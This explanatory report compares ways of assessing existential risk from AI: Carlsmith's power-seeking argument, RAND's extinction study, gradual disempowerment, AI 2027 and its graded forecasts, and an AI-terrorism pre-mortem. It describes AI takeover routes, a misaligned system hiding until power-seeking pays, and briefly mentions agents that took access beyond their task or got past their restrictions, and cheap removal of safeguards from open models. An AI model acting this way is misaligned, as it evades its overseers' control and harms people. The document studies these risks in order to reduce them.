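He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He defends some of the probabilities more fully than others. He bases the 65% for the first premise on forecasts that he doesn't defend in the report, and he admits he has thought little about the sixth premise.

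On the third premise, he expects developers to struggle to control a system's objectives when they can select only for behaviour they can measure. But he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a world that had suffered this much damage could still recover.

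Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable". His central figure moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and varying the premises from low to high values gives results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gives two reasons to distrust the estimate: detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern.

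The reviewers' estimates differed even more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Superforecasters who reviewed the report for a forecasting company in 2023 gave a combined estimate of 1%. They thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, at 80%, 90% and 58%. But they gave only 25%, 5% and 40% to the last three, which depend on how much damage misaligned systems do, whether people contain it, and how bad losing power would be.

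Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives about 0.2%, not 1%. This isn't necessarily an error, because a group's typical answers to six questions need not multiply to its typical answer to the whole. But the result can differ fivefold depending on how someone combines the group's views.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method pushed his estimate down through an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone making this error divides a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. A person who cautiously puts every step at 50% gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six, even if both chains describe the same events.

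Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, and that people may fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have already come true. The fifth premise, for example, is about whether permanent disempowerment would follow in a world where dangerous systems have been hard to make safe and have already caused $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gives it 40%. Someone who pictures the present world instead might give it 10%, which would lower the final figure from 5% to 1.3%.

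Soares's remedy is to write the case for survival as a chain too. If survival requires several things, such as enough time and a competent research community, multiplying their probabilities makes it look unlikely. Carlsmith replies that survival might not require all of them. For example, a mediocre research effort could be enough if the problem turns out to be easy.

He also argues that some claims do require several things to happen, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In his view, it takes skill to choose steps that reflect how the events depend on one another, and a very short argument can leave necessary steps unstated. His own three-premise version uses 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gives about 5%. This is a weak test, as he largely concedes, because he was already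 used to the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

The fallacy is a reason to distrust a low estimate, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreements about the world. Soares expects a sufficiently capable system to be able to design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once, and doesn't expect a stage at which failures cost trillions of dollars but people can still recover. Carlsmith thinks such scenarios are harder to construct without technologies of that kind or unlimited hacking ability.

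### Whether the premises have enough support

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the argument from the other side. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that others often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

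Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's conclusion needs the third claim, while many authors defend only the first and assume that the second follows from it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Researchers have many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples, but objects that many involve very simple systems and that none shows anything close to a willingness to disempower humanity. Language models understand much more than these simple systems about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with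 tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That refusal is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it can act. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to Thorstad's second claim, since OpenAI's agents took access that helped with their task, to someone else's detriment, but it gives very little support to the third.

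Carlsmith can answer that his estimates already account for such doubts, since he gave the third premise a probability of only 40%. He also allows that a system might seek power in unintended ways and still be unwilling to harm people directly. But giving the premise a low probability doesn't replace arguing for it, and Thorstad is right that a claim this strong needs a strong argument.

Thorstad's criticism doesn't include an alternative estimate. He has explained in an online discussion that when he calls arguments inconclusive, he wants readers to decide how weak the arguments are and what probabilities follow. A reader who accepts everything he says could reduce Carlsmith's 5% to 1% or to one in a million.

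### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from human extinction and looked for ways AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat".

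Their criterion was the death of every human being, so they didn't count the collapse of civilisation. They also ignored whether an AI system would want to cause extinction and asked only whether it could. They examined three threats:

- Nuclear war: Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, the team thought some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
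- Pathogens: A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
- Climate: Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be, if an AI system could get them made without anyone stopping it.

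The team therefore could not rule out engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the planet. It concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

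The strict criterion made it possible to calculate parts of the problem. If 4,000 survivors could revive the species, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in two million. But it also limits what an assessor can conclude from the study. A nuclear war that left a million people alive would not count as extinction, and neither would a world in which everyone survived under the permanent control of AI systems, the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise. Scientific American's account also covers only three familiar threats, so the study provides little evidence against a route through new technology, such as the machines Soares describes.

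Vermeer rejects halting AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. He recommends measures that would reduce the danger whoever caused it: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He arrived at these measures by working backwards to the physical means an attacker would need.

### Loss of control without a decisive event

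Carlsmith and RAND both describe AI systems that act against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a route that doesn't require any system to plan a takeover. The economy, the state and culture have served people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to resist losing it in another.

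Such a process could lead to catastrophe without any single worst moment. Suppose that each year organisations hand AI a tenth of the decisions that people still make. People would make about half of the original decisions after seven years and about a tenth after 22. Each annual change might look like good management.

Several of the tests that assessors use may not cover this process. It could fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because the economy might grow throughout and nobody would have to die. Carlsmith's estimate excludes it because he considers only scenarios that centre on misaligned systems seeking power. Chin lists gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks, but says that developers' capability assessments typically cover only three of them: weapons, cyber attacks and sudden loss of control.

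A step-by-step pathway can still describe one turn of the loop. A company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper. The government then collects less of its revenue from wages and more from the owners of AI, so it gives more weight to what those owners want. It passes rules that make further replacement easier, and other companies follow. Economists could check each link against data on wages, taxes and lobbying.

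The pathway doesn't show whether the loop continues. Voters might respond by taxing AI more heavily, or companies might find that customers prefer human staff. Multiplying six probabilities models this poorly, because the outcome depends on how strongly each change drives the next and how quickly people push back. Chin associates such feedback with non-linear risks, in which small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. For these he recommends methods that study the whole system, and regulation focused on the constraints that prevent harm.

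In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take another approach, deriving three risk indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Someone monitoring a fishery can notice that a stock is losing its ability to recover without first listing everything that might kill the fish. Similar indicators for society would be useful if they gave warning while people could still change course. Nobody has yet been able to test such indicators against a real case of disempowerment, so their reliability is as uncertain as that of Carlsmith's probabilities.

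It is therefore reasonable here to demand a specific causal pathway, if that means stating a mechanism and the conditions that keep it going, but not a triggering event, because the absence of one is part of the scenario.

### Forward stories, backward searches and pre-mortems

*AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known scenario that runs forward from the present. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, leading forecaster Eli Lifland and several colleagues tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence before the end of the year. When Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced the scenario, they stressed that they were highly uncertain and hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality".

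The main difficulty, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), is that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses, even if each is unlikely. Writers who tell a story in order have to say what each government and company would do next, which can reveal gaps that a list of premises would hide. But readers may find a vivid story more convincing because of its details, even though each detail makes the whole story less probable.

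Working backwards from an ending, as RAND did, means analysts don't have to guess the order of events. It is a good way to find what a harm requires, and those requirements can become targets for prevention. The results depend on which endings the analysts choose and give little idea of when anything might happen.

A pre-mortem also starts from a disaster, but its writers assume it has already happened and try to work out what went wrong. Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about a much nearer event, a terrorist attack that AI made possible. Co-author Stephen Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as some AI laws do. They wanted to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to make the debate afterwards better informed.

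Their most specific prediction is that the attackers will probably use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. Casper thinks such risks are credible within months or a year or two, if not already. He estimates that open models reliably trail closed ones by about six months, and that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. He therefore suggested that an open model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

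The pre-mortem can be concrete because most of what it describes already exists and can be studied, including terrorists, open models and the laws that would apply. Its recommendations follow from how existing safeguards fail. Anyone writing a pre-mortem for 2070 would have to invent the AI systems, the institutions overseeing them and the mistakes they made, so the result would be about as speculative as a story told forward from the present.

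### Grading AI 2027

The early predictions in a long-run scenario can be checked before the scenario ends. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* forecasts for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, it estimated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace.

| What *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 | What happened |
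|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI was valued at that level as of October |
| A lead of three to nine months over rivals | The graders put the lead at zero to two months |

Overall, the graders put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as expected, so the graders averaged over categories to stop it from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

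The result for coding time horizons was harder to interpret, because they had grown at 1.04 times the pace in the group's central model for the scenario but only 0.66 times the pace in a graph it had published, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of research was also well behind, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, explained that they had changed their minds more about the level of this effect than about its rate of growth.

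The group then used the 65% figure to adjust its dates. The rapid phase was originally set to begin at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the beginning to late 2027, and the end moves to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group's model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group's later estimates of the pace were higher, so the 65% describes 2025 rather than the current rate.

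AI Futures Project also graded the story's qualitative claims and found most of them on pace, but it was judging its own work, and it admits that one passage described things that were already true when the story was published. One reader complained that a claim about how often companies update their models never defined "frequently". Still, because the project published numbers, anyone could see where the scenario had gone wrong, which few long-run scenarios allow. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but puts the chance of that prediction coming true at about 6% and regrets that the company made no intermediate predictions.

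### How far early success supports later steps

Soares argues, and Carlsmith agrees, that correct early predictions should count as strong evidence for the thinking behind a scenario. The future usually surprises people, so if the first stages happen as someone clearly predicted, their reasoning was probably at least partly right, and the later stages deserve more confidence too.

That is a good argument where the later steps rest on the same assumptions as the early ones, but people who agree about the early steps may disagree about what follows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect general AI to take a long time without expecting slow gains on benchmarks if they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly. It cites this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, which means that a year of rising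 scores would not settle their disagreement.

How much an observation should change the probability of a scenario depends on how likely that observation would be under the rival scenario. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a rapid takeoff in AI research a 20% chance. If high benchmark scores this year are 80% likely with a takeoff coming and 70% likely in a slower future, seeing them raises the 20% only to about 22%. Seeing AI double the speed of research, which is 60% likely if a takeoff is coming and 10% likely otherwise, would raise the 20% to 60%.

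The evidence on research speed is mixed. The graders cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, and a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding output. They think even a doubling of coding output would speed up research by much less, because experiments also need computing power.

Kokotajlo's earlier record illustrates which kinds of step are hardest to predict. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author also worked on *AI 2027*, he was right about most things. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had expected, American restrictions on chip exports came more than a year early, and the wave of AI propaganda he had predicted did not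 appear. To forecast the propaganda, he had to judge how society would react to a capability, and most of Carlsmith's later premises require the same kind of judgement.

### What would count against a scenario

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that are easier to compare with evidence. It adds situational awareness as a precondition, and testers can already study that, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the later claims, observations that a scenario's supporters don't expect would be the most useful.

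| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build (Carlsmith's third premise) | Developers cheaply remove power-seeking, and independent testers can't bring it back even in stronger models |
| People fail to contain the damage (his fourth and fifth) | After serious incidents, companies and governments fix the cause and the same failure doesn't return |
| Automated coding soon leads to superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | AI does nearly all coding for two years, but research gets little faster |
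| People gradually lose influence (*Gradual Disempowerment*) | AI does most work, but people keep their share of income and can still reverse its use |

The second row already has some evidence on both sides. Carlsmith thought people might respond to failures, and OpenAI did tighten its controls after the Hugging Face attack, but another agent still got past its restrictions in September. Neither incident came near $1 trillion of damage, so they are only weak evidence about how people would handle a much larger failure.

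Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system might behave well long after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of detection. If so, years without incident would be only modest evidence of safety. But if someone counts misbehaviour as evidence of misalignment and assumes that a well-behaved system is hiding it, their claim can't be tested. To make it testable, they would have to predict what should happen earlier, for example that weaker models will seek power clumsily enough for testers to notice.

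Forecasters can also protect a scenario from refutation by changing its date. The graders compare the world with their scenario, ask whether events are roughly on track or heading in a different direction, and adjust the speed if they are on track. That is sensible, but a forecaster who only ever adjusts the speed can explain any delay. Setting a limit beforehand would prevent this. For example, forecasters could agree to drop the rapid takeoff if coding has been fully automated for two years without a large increase in the pace of research.

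Warnings can also change the outcome. If governments read *AI 2027*, slow the race it describes and avoid the catastrophe, the forecast will have failed even if its mechanism was right. To judge the scenario fairly, an assessor would need to know whether the dangerous conditions never appeared or people removed them.
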